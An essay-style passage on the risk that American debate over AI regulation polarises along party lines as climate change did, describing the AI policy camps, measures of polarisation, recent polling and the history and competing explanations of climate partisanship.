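# Polarisation of the AI debate and the lessons of climate change

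## The camps in the AI debate and what polarisation means

Artificial intelligence became a subject of mass political argument after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Commentators soon began to sort the participants into two sides, one that wants AI built quickly with few new rules and one that wants limits on what companies build or how fast. Polarisation of the AI debate means that such sides harden into opposed groups with little middle ground. Many people who work on AI policy fear that AI will follow climate change in the United States, where a concern that both parties once shared became a mark of party loyalty.

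### The comparison with climate change

*AI safety can't afford a second cause* gives a forceful version of the warning. The essay was published on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about catastrophic AI risk write. It argues that climate campaigners had as universal a message as anyone could want, the survival of the planet for everybody's children, and that this did not protect them from polarisation. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions presenting climate concern as a left-wing hobby. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, also resembled policies the left already favoured. Campaigners then took up many unrelated causes, and persuadable Republicans concluded that climate policy came with a wider programme they disliked.

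The essayist sees the same conditions in AI. Rules would burden some of the richest companies in the world, and "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing while "beat China" sounds right-wing. The essayist argues that agreement between the parties is unstable because opponents of regulation gain by breaking it, so it lasts only while somebody works to maintain it. The essay therefore recommends cultivating champions in both parties, giving each side its own reason to care, and keeping quiet about unrelated politics.

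Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, adds two similarities: both debates centre on a point of no return (a climate tipping point, or the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves), and both problems may lack political will more than technical solutions. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a campaigner who has spent most of their career on climate change finds the form of the AI arguments oddly familiar, but warns that some AI risks may develop much faster, leaving less time to learn. In its strongest form, the argument is that AI has the features that split the climate debate, that a split would stall legislation, and that people who want a middle ground must build it before the parties choose sides.

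There are reasons for caution about the comparison. Dahlgren thinks the effects of advanced AI are less well understood than those of warming. A commenter on the LessWrong essay called its account of climate politics too simple, citing Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters divide about evenly on climate action. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* reports that American opinion on the environment is more partisan than opinion on other issues, in other countries, or in the United States at other times. This finding supports the warning by suggesting that the split was avoidable, but it weakens the forecast because an unusual case is a poor guide to the next one. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* also cautions against learning too much from one example.

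### What polarisation means

Political scientists use the word for several different things, and the AI debate can show one without the others.

Issue polarisation occurs when two groups' views on a question move apart and fewer people remain in between. For example, a public with mild doubts about AI would polarise if half came to want a ban and the other half no rules at all. Polarisation concerns a particular question, so a country can agree about a danger and divide over the remedy. In an AP-NORC poll carried by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) relays a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while respondents split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind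 other countries.

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a survey question. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favour a licensing law, the gap is 20 points. The gap can widen without anyone changing their mind about the law, because people can switch parties. If two parties each have 100 supporters, 50 of whom favour the law, the gap is zero. If 30 of the law's supporters then move from party B to party A, and 30 of its opponents move from A to B, party A has 80 in favour and party B has 20. The gap is now 60 points, though 100 of the 200 people still favour the law.

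*Mass Polarization* (Lelkes, 2016) used American survey data from 1972 to 2012 to examine whether the public had split into two clusters of opinion, and how far the views of Democrats and Republicans still overlapped. It found that the views of Democrats and Republicans overlapped less than before and that each group's positions had become more consistent, but that the public as a whole had not split into two clusters. A widening partisan gap in AI polls would therefore not be enough to show that moderate views had become rare.

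Affective polarisation is growing dislike of the other side, whether or not disagreement over policy also grows. For example, a parent may come to dread a child marrying into a family that votes the other way, even though both families want the same laws. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting the rating of the opposing party from that of their own. The difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mostly because people felt colder towards the other party. In one experiment, about 80% of partisans picked the scholarship applicant from their own party, and they seldom switched when the other applicant had clearly better grades. Iyengar and colleagues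 stress that dislike can grow while differences over policy shrink. That matters for a new subject like AI, because a party's position on it can attract hostility that has nothing to do with AI.

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue is theirs. Democrats considering a run for president sent such cues in 2026 when they stepped up their criticism of AI. Cues can also repel the other party's voters. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that signals from Democratic leaders caused a backlash that made Republican voters more sceptical of climate science.

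Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Two polls published a week apart suggest that neither American party owned AI in September 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

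### The camps

Three groups account for much of the argument, though plenty of people belong to none of them or to more than one.

Accelerationists want AI built fast with few new rules. Their moral argument, as the British magazine Prospect summarises it, is that AI will save lives and that people today owe it to future generations to speed up the research. Their political argument is that regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports a version of this argument from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who says that if OpenAI and its rival Anthropic believe AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without asking Washington to hold back their competitors. The tone can be harsh, as when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a manifesto of October 2023, linked worries about the pace of AI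 to a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

AI safety advocates want rules or limits mainly because advanced AI could cause catastrophe or escape human control. They argue that it is dangerous to build something more capable than its makers without a reliable way to control it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field's modern methods, are among them. The advocates' demands range from more research to a complete halt. At the far end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Some company leaders also raise the alarm. By September 2026, Basu reports, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower pace at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

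AI ethics advocates want rules mainly because of present harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay sympathetic to them, lists policing tools that fall hardest on people of colour, hiring software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic, low-paid work for OpenAI. Ethics advocates complain that talk of extinction distracts regulators from these harms. Some reject the idea that they are in a quarrel between two wings of one movement. In a piece that OODA Loop reposted, a writer from this side told journalists that talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics was ahistorical.

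The camps share some suspicions. The Schneier on Security essay warns that rules favoured by the leading AI companies would be expensive to comply with and would keep start-ups out, and accelerationists say much the same.

### How three camps become two

In 2023, observers disagreed about how many camps the AI debate had. An article from the University of Edinburgh that year described two, "boomers" and "doomers". In June, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted at least three extremes: people trying to ward off doomsday, Andreessen's laissez-faire, and the firmly negative stance of the technology critic Meredith Whittaker. The columnist concluded that a nuanced middle would be harder to find with three poles than with two. In September, Schneier on Security described a different set of three: doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who argue from national security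 and competition with China. It placed a prominent call to accelerate AI among the warriors.

A LessWrong post of the same year, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, distinguishes "boosters", "doomers" and "realists", who correspond roughly to accelerationists, AI safety advocates and AI ethics advocates. The realists also include some analysts who mainly fear foreign rivals. According to the post, two of the groups side against the third on almost any single question, but which two depends on the question.

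| Question, as of 2023 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI research pose an existential threat? | AI safety advocates | Accelerationists, AI ethics advocates |
| Is over-regulation a bigger threat than under-regulation? | Accelerationists | AI safety advocates, AI ethics advocates |
| Is AI of broadly human ability likely within five years? | Accelerationists, AI safety advocates | AI ethics advocates |
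| Is the European Union's draft AI Act a good start? | AI ethics advocates | Accelerationists, AI safety advocates |

In a public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, part of the Canadian Munk Debates series, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun regarded the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve, while Mitchell worried more about job losses and disinformation. The post's writer found both opponents persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments, because they had little in common beyond their conclusion.

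The question about the AI Act matters most for politics because a legislator can vote only for or against a bill. The writer expected boosters to oppose the Act because it would stifle innovation, and doomers to oppose it because it missed the main risk. Their reasons are opposed, but a vote count would put them on the same side. A different bill would put a different pair of groups together. Two lasting camps can form if the same groups end up together on bill after bill, or if money and press coverage sort everyone on one scale.

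That sorting was visible in the 2026 congressional elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, distinguishes six factions, adding left-wing populists, pro-Trump populists and pragmatists to the three above. A tracker of AI-focused super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) labelled them "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide the factions. The "pro-safety" label covered both a network, funded largely by Anthropic, that wants both parties to take up AI safety and a set of groups that wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

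### Camps, parties and compromise

Warnings about polarisation often conflate three claims: that camps exist, that the camps match the political parties, and that they leave no room for compromise. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that camps exist is the safest of these, as long as individuals aren't expected to fit neatly into them. Readers of the post that divided the debate into three sides pointed out that Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, and that the heads of the big laboratories think AI is very dangerous but build it anyway. The writer agreed that positions need to be separated from the people who hold them.

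The camps in the AI debate only partly match the political parties, and the match has changed over time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans were consistently less supportive of regulation, but a majority had come to favour it by 2023, and the gap between the parties showed signs of narrowing. In September 2026 Basu described a president wholly committed to speed and a Democratic Party that felt the urgency but could not agree on what to do. Republicans were also divided. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that development must slow.

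By the end of October the Democrats were drawing together. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 social media posts and 3,868 press releases tied to 21 possible presidential candidates. Mentions of technology had nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases since January. The research was done for a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, and it counted all mentions of technology, many of them about data centres and phones in schools. The figures are better evidence of rising attention than of a settled party position on AI.

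The claim that no compromise is possible needs the most proof, and the other two claims don't prove it. Parties can disagree about a danger and still pass a law about it. Basu judged consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable" in 2026 and probably until early 2029, but also described a plan by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The obstacle Basu names for any such measure is the president's veto, which depends on who holds office and could stop a bill that most legislators supported.

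### Two senses of "middle ground"

Calls for a middle ground can mean a middle belief or a middle policy. A middle belief lies between two extremes. If an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand and a pessimist puts it at one in three, someone who puts it at one in twenty holds a middle belief. A middle policy is one that people with different beliefs can accept. For example, the optimist and the pessimist might both vote for a rule that makes AI companies publish the results of their safety tests. The optimist expects the results to reassure the public and prevent stricter laws, while the pessimist expects them to alarm people. Both can support the rule without changing their beliefs, and the person at one in twenty might still vote against it as useless paperwork.

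A middle belief and a middle policy take different work to reach and can fail in different ways. Being in the middle doesn't make a belief true. If the real chance of catastrophe is one in three, the moderate is badly wrong, and so is the optimist. A middle policy needs no agreement about the odds, but it can be too weak to matter if the pessimist is right, or a needless burden if the optimist is. The Thune–Klobuchar plan is a middle ground in the policy sense. So is the aim of *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, which argues for seeking allies in both parties for the view that AI might kill everyone, though that view is not a moderate one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* also takes a middle position on policy, calling both near-zero federal regulation and a draconian pause politically unsustainable. That is a forecast of what voters will tolerate, and it leaves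 open how dangerous AI is.

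## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

The warning that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did, relies on a particular history. In the 1980s American politicians of both parties treated global warming as a problem that government should study and perhaps act on. By 2008 Democrats and Republicans held clearly different views of how serious it was. Researchers agree on most of the events in between but disagree about which mattered.

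### Shared concern in the 1980s

Environmental protection had Republican support before it became a Democratic cause. Republican President Richard Nixon helped enact several major environmental laws and created the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pollution. Ronald Reagan came to office in 1981 promising smaller government, and his administration tried to cut a new centre for climate research. Al Gore, a Democratic congressman who had studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to investigate global warming, led hearings against the cuts, and part of the programme survived.

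Yet Reagan's administration also played the main role in designing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The Senate unanimously approved the ozone treaty that Reagan praised. In 1992 George H. W. Bush's administration supported the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change, and the Senate approved it without recording individual votes, as it usually does when the outcome is not in doubt.

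Voters were moving the same way. The longest series on the subject comes from the General Social Survey, which asked Americans in most years from 1974 to 2012 whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on protecting the environment. As AI Impacts reads the data, Democrats in the late 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little". Support for more spending then rose sharply, and faster among Republicans, closing the gap by the end of the 1980s. In 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted more spending.

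The sociologists McCright, Xiao and Dunlap analysed the same survey and described the early years a little differently. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, they found that a gap had always existed and held steady from 1974 to 1990. In both accounts, the gap was not growing before 1990 and grew a great deal afterwards.

### Alliances on both sides, 1988–1992

In the summer of 1988, drought hit much of the country, fires burned in Yellowstone, and the Mississippi ran so low that barges struggled to pass. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told Congress and reporters that he was 99% certain the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many of his colleagues thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked him in public.

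Environmental groups had until then taken only an occasional interest in warming, but they now made it a main cause, partly because it connected their separate concerns. Burning coal and clearing forest both add carbon dioxide to the air, so people who cared about clean air, tropical forests or saving energy could all cite warming in support of their cause. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, was unusually frank about this appeal, saying that even if the theory of warming was wrong, acting on it would mean saving energy, which was good policy anyway. A sceptic could fairly take that as a sign that some supporters had wanted these policies before they took up warming.

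Scientists and environmentalists found their political allies mostly among Democrats, above all Al Gore. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed them.

Opponents of emissions limits organised in the same years. The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal and manufacturing firms set up in 1989, spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. This money went overwhelmingly to Republicans, though few people could have been sure of that at the start. Fossil-fuel companies had shown only a small preference for the party, although it was friendlier to business and oil-producing states leaned its way.

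Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and hired sceptical scientists. In their publications, they mainly argued that the science was highly uncertain and that action would harm the economy. In 1991 the Marshall Institute became the first major think tank to issue a sceptical publication. Most other conservative think tanks took no public position on climate change until about 1996.

### The energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol

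In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It would have taxed energy rather than emissions, though people sometimes remember it as a carbon tax. It covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon dioxide, but not solar, wind or geothermal power. To win votes, the administration exempted some industries. Each exemption weakened the tax and encouraged other industries to ask for their own, and the bill became no more popular in Congress. A much smaller gasoline tax replaced it.

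Backing the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Newt Gingrich led the Republicans to their first House majority in 40 years. The tax was one of several causes of the Republican victory. Gun owners had also organised against a ban on assault rifles, and Gingrich ran a national campaign, whereas earlier leaders had fought seat by seat.

The new majority held fewer hearings on climate change, and its committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists. Newspapers began to quote the two groups as if the field were evenly divided. Earlier hearings and news reports had mostly presented the scientific consensus.

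The last unanimous act on climate change came in 1997, when the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel Resolution ahead of a summit in Kyoto that would set limits on emissions. In it, senators declared that they would not support a treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto talks nearly collapsed, and Gore, now vice president, flew in on the last day to rescue them. The resulting protocol put no limits on developing countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed two thirds of the votes.

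The administration campaigned for the treaty in the press, and conservative think tanks responded with far more sceptical material than before. Surveys taken before and after the debate showed that more people had become aware of the issue, but the overall shares who believed in warming and wanted the government to act had not changed. Strong Democrats, however, had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

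### From Kyoto to 2008

George W. Bush announced after taking office in 2001 that the United States would not meet its Kyoto obligations, and he reduced funding for climate science. The partisan gap then kept growing even though two of its possible causes weakened. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded, with some former members accepting that warming was real, and by 2004 the mainstream press had stopped presenting the science as evenly disputed.

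Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared in 2006, a year of record media attention to global warming. Big Think reported that in Gallup's next annual survey, worry rose further among Democrats, while the overwhelming majority of Republicans remained unmoved. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* describes a later study in which Dunlap found that Democrats were growing more concerned, while Republicans remained relatively unconcerned, dismissive of the science and distrustful of news reports about it.

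Republican leaders were still divided. In California, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. Senator John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, had co-sponsored a national version. Both belonged to a shrinking wing of the party. The broader shift among politicians had begun much earlier. Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment?* reproduces a chart by McCright and colleagues of the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gave members of Congress for their votes. The two parties' average scores diverged in the early 1990s.

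### How far apart voters are now

By 2012, the end of the General Social Survey series, Democrats' support for more environmental spending was roughly where it had been in 1990, but Republicans' support had fallen sharply. The question is an imperfect measure of views on climate change because it covers the whole environment and a person may oppose all kinds of spending. Later surveys include questions about warming itself.

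| Survey question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| The same | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity (Pew) | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
| The same | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 points |
| The federal government does too little about climate change (Pew) | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

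*Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports the Gallup figures, from a March 2026 survey. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports the Pew figures, from a survey in the same month. Gallup's shares are higher partly because it asks people to choose between human pollution and natural change, while Pew also offers "no solid evidence" and "not sure". In the Pew survey, 37% of Republicans blamed natural patterns, 23% saw no solid evidence of warming and 19% were unsure.

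The two parties have moved in opposite directions since 2001, but over the past ten years of the Pew series, Republicans have stayed at around a fifth while Democrats have risen by nine points. Gallup found that the average share of Democrats who worry "a great deal" about warming was 20 points higher after 2017 than between 2009 and 2016. The Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, with a record low of 6% in 2026. Among independents, the share who blame human pollution for warming rose from 59% in 2001 to 65%.

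Party totals don't show whether people changed their minds or changed parties, and they also hide some agreement. Kennedy and Pula report that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change, although only 22% think climate change is doing much harm in the United States. Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 say the government does too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

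### Heninger's explanation: avoidable choices

Jeffrey Heninger's report for AI Impacts, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), argues that the partisan split over environmentalism was not inevitable. Belief in small government can't explain why Republicans stopped supporting climate diplomacy, because the party held that belief both under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, when it supported climate diplomacy, and in the 2000s, when it did not. General features of modern politics can't explain the change either, because conservative parties in many other countries did not turn against environmentalism. Heninger condenses the argument in a series of online posts, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

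The remaining explanation is the decisions of particular people. Climate scientists and environmentalists sought allies among Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Democrats in office then produced a badly designed tax and a treaty whose terms the Senate had already rejected. These failures gave fossil-fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. Heninger argues that environmentalists missed a chance in the early 1990s, when most conservative think tanks had not yet taken a position and some might have been won over.

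A critic recommended rejecting Heninger's report in a mock peer review. The critic agreed that Heninger had documented the partisan split well and was somewhat persuaded that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame. But the critic objected to the claim about the environmental movement, finding very little evidence that environmentalists could have built ties with congressional Republicans and no evidence that they had dealt with only one side.

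This objection holds, because most of Heninger's evidence concerns Gore and the Clinton administration, not the environmental movement. Neglect is hard to document, since outreach that never happened leaves few records. But the argument needs at least one prominent Republican whom environmentalists could have recruited and did not, and an account of what that person would have changed. The critic doubted that the movement could have created a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. McCain came close to being one in the 2000s, and the gap between the parties widened anyway, although by then they had been separating for a decade.

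The critic also asked why Gore's campaign against Reagan's research cuts did not polarise the issue at the time, which is the strongest objection to Heninger's account. Gore held those hearings in the 1980s, while Republican voters were becoming more favourable to environmental spending, so an alliance between climate scientists and a prominent Democrat was evidently not enough to drive Republicans away.

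The critic proposed instead that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that both were strong enough to capture a party. On this view, the clash came in the 1990s because policies that would seriously hurt the companies first appeared then. Heninger's comparison of the decades does not rule this out. A panel of experts and a framework treaty cost the oil and coal industries little, so Republican support for them is weak evidence of how the party would have received an energy tax or binding limits. Still, "inevitable" is too strong, because the companies had no strong attachment to the Republicans at the outset and some of them later accepted the science.

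Two other objections hold only in part. The critic warned that other countries make poor evidence because the United States is unusual. Other countries do show that a conservative party can accept climate policy, but they can't show that the Republican Party would have. Supporters of different parties have also moved apart on climate policy in other English-speaking countries and much of western Europe, so the American split is less exceptional than it once looked. The critic also suggested that the energy tax and Kyoto might have been reasonable gambles that failed. That is fair for the tax but much less convincing for Kyoto, because the Senate had stated its opposition beforehand.

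### Industry money

The most familiar explanation is that the fossil-fuel industry and its allies were the main cause. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap attribute the widening of the partisan gap after 1990 to conservative foundations, think tanks and elites who, as quoted in The Society Pages, "mobilized to challenge the legitimacy of environmental problems". The industry had the money and a clear motive, since deep cuts in emissions would have destroyed its business or forced it into another one. The two claims that think tanks repeated became the standard Republican case.

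The timing fits less well, because legislators' votes were already diverging in the early 1990s, but sceptical publications became common only in 1996 and 1997, after the Republicans had taken the House. Heninger was unsure whether the think tanks led Republicans in Congress or followed them.

A second doubt is whether the campaign reached ordinary voters. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on who deserves the blame for climate denial, Merkley and Stecula contend that there is little evidence that industry misinformation had a meaningful direct influence on the public. This doesn't rule out indirect influence through politicians, such as a committee chairman who reads a think tank's newsletter and calls its author to testify.

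### Party cues

Most people don't have the time or training to judge climate science, so they rely on shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) describes voters following signals from their preferred party and media almost mechanically, with little regard for accuracy.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether political elites shape public doubts about climate change by comparing it with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives disagree with scientists. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about warming but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should have had a similar effect on both. Tesler also found that ideological cues strongly affected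 opinion on warming in comparisons across periods and countries and in an experiment.

Merkley and Stecula argue that the most important cues came from the other party. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to count the kinds of messages in the news over the same period. Scepticism among Republicans and in the public as a whole tracked cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They supported this with an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they add that Republicans overwhelmingly heard about the dangers of warming from politicians of the opposing party and ideology.

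This explanation accounts for why the gap kept growing after the press stopped giving sceptics equal space, which the industry explanation struggles to do, because more coverage of climate change meant more coverage of Gore. The polls are better evidence of timing than of cause. Democratic leaders speak most about the climate when they have a bill or a treaty to promote, which is also when industry spends most on opposing it and Republican leaders have most reason to object. The experiment separates these influences better, but it measures how people paid to take surveys reacted to a single message, not the effect of twenty years of messages.

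### Dislike of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014) offer a psychological explanation in *Solution Aversion*. They argue that people become more sceptical of a problem when they dislike its best-known solution, even though the solution logically has no bearing on whether the problem exists. They ran four studies, three on the environment and one on crime.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes a climate experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the rise. Some were given a policy that emphasised a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others one that emphasised the free market, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those given the regulatory policy believed that temperatures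 would rise at least as much as the statement had said, compared with 55% of those given the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

The crime study tested liberals for the same effect. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. The effect therefore occurs among liberals as well as conservatives, which is the main reason the finding is relevant to other subjects, including AI.

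The results are striking, but the samples were small. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, according to Duke University. With two parties and two versions of the policy, each percentage is probably based on a few dozen people, and the researchers called for larger samples. Participants also answered minutes after reading a paragraph, so their answers may not last.

Solution aversion fits the order of events. Republicans accepted climate science while the policies on offer were research and diplomacy, and many stopped accepting it once the policies were an energy tax and limits on emissions. *Polarizing Climate Politics in America* (Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues, 2018) also supports this explanation. It draws on congressional hearings and interviews with the most influential people in federal climate policy, and finds high polarisation over the type of policy and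 the federal government's role in regulating carbon dioxide. But dislike of regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the party also turned against cap-and-trade, which relies on a market and had been sponsored by prominent Republicans.

### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the evidence is compatible with all four explanations because they describe different stages. The most plausible sequence starts with proposals that imposed real costs. Industry then had a reason to pay for opposition, and Republican leaders had a cause that won elections. Voters on both sides took their cues from the fight. The Kyoto surveys are the best evidence for this last step because they show strong partisans moving in opposite directions within months.

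The explanations differ on what could have prevented the split. If Heninger is right, a few well-placed Republican allies in 1991 might have been enough. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that it would have mattered who spoke about the issue, and that more publicity from Democrats would have made things worse. On Campbell and Kay's account, the design of the policy was decisive, and a bill built around technology would have met less disbelief than a tax. If the critic is right that a clash of interests was the cause, allies, speakers and policy design could at most have delayed the split. No American evidence settles this, because the United States is a single case. Legislators' votes diverged before Kyoto and before most of the sceptical publications, which is some evidence that the split began with costs and leaders rather than think tanks.

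### A fixed identity or a political tool

There is also disagreement over whether the divide keeps widening or rises and falls. In *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, Leifeld and Fisher (2025) distinguish two views. On the intrinsic view, climate beliefs have become part of people's identity and the sides keep moving apart. On the instrumental view, polarisation rises and falls because politicians play up the division when it helps them and drop it when it does not. Leifeld and Fisher tested both views on political debate during Barack Obama's second term.

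They coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Ohio. For each statement they recorded who was speaking, which of nine beliefs about the climate it concerned and whether the speaker agreed. They then linked pairs of organisations that agreed or contradicted each other, and repeated this for a window of time that moved forward week by week. An algorithm divided the participants into two equal groups as sharply as it could. The score measured how close the debate came to a perfect split, in which everyone agrees with their own group and opposes everyone in the other.

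Polarisation in Congress peaked between May and September 2015, around the release of the Clean Power Plan, Obama's rule to cut emissions from power stations. It had reached a smaller peak that February, when Congress approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline against Obama's wishes. By the summer of 2016, in the middle of a presidential campaign, it was low again. Polarisation in the state newspapers had its own peaks, often over local disputes such as how much Nevada should pay households for solar power.

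Outside events had little visible effect. A devastating typhoon in the Philippines, a severe American cold spell and the IPCC's reports mostly fell in quiet periods; Ohio's newspapers were the one exception. Leifeld and Fisher argue that people can blame an opponent for a rule made by the other party but not for a storm.

The study supports the instrumental view of what politicians *say*, with some reservations. The score rises when more people take part, so a peak partly reflects the size of the debate as well as its bitterness. Leifeld and Fisher defend this by arguing that mobilising people is part of polarising them. They matched events to peaks by eye. They counted the Paris climate conference of December 2015, which fell in a polarised period, as a domestic event because of Obama's leading role. Counting it as an outside event would have made the contrast between domestic and outside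 events less clear.

The study also does not show that politicians' beliefs rise and fall, because, as Leifeld and Fisher acknowledge, politicians may hold constant views and voice them only when it benefits them. Their earlier work is consistent with this. Debate in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 was more consensual than in the one before, as agreement on the science emerged while disputes over economics and policy tools continued. The credibility of the science came under attack again after the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to government spending, won many seats in 2010, and after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Voters have shown no such lull in recent years. The gap between the parties over the human cause of warming has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016, including the one taken in the year of the lull in Congress.

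## What the split cost American climate policy

People who warn that AI could become as polarised as climate change assume that the split harmed American climate policy. It could have done so by leading Congress to pass fewer laws and each administration to undo more of its predecessor's work. Both happened, but it is much easier to link the split to the reversals than to the missing laws.

### The record of laws and treaties

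In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Heninger tries to measure the missing laws by counting the major environmental laws that Congress passed in each presidential term since 1945. Heninger started with the 14 laws that appear in either of two official guides, a 2013 summary of the main statutes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers and the Library of Congress's guide to significant environmental legislation. These laws include the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. Heninger then added their major precursors and the amendments that Wikipedia lists as major, so that a big revision of an old law would count as much as a new one.

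Congress passed clearly more environmental laws in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in the decades before or after. The decline began in the 1990s, as the parties moved apart.

The count leaves out laws that work through taxes and spending, because the official guides cover pollution, endangered species and environmental review. It therefore omits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate investment in American history. It also gives an amendment the same weight as a founding statute. Some decline was likely whatever the politics, because Congress needs to create a framework for clean air only once, and the EPA can then write new rules under it. The count also doesn't compare environmental law with other subjects. If Congress passed fewer major laws on housing or immigration after 1990 as well, the cause may lie more in Congress than in environmental politics.

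Heninger's treaty record shows the same pattern, with fewer cases. In the 1970s and 1980s the Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties, on trade in endangered species, pollution from ships, air pollution that crosses borders, and the ozone layer. It approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992. Between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four more treaties that it never ratified, on hazardous waste, biodiversity, long-lasting pollutants and greenhouse gases (the Kyoto Protocol). Heninger writes that the Senate refused to ratify them, which is too strong for Kyoto at least, since Clinton never submitted it. Negotiators have since designed agreements, including the Paris Agreement of 2015, so that the United States can join without a Senate vote, which leaves American membership up to each president.

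The party fight does not seem to have brought climate change more public attention either. Heninger found that mentions of ozone, deforestation and acid rain in English-language books peaked in the early 1990s, while mentions of climate change levelled off until the mid-2000s and then grew again. Books are a rough measure of public attention.

### What the Waxman–Markey bill traded

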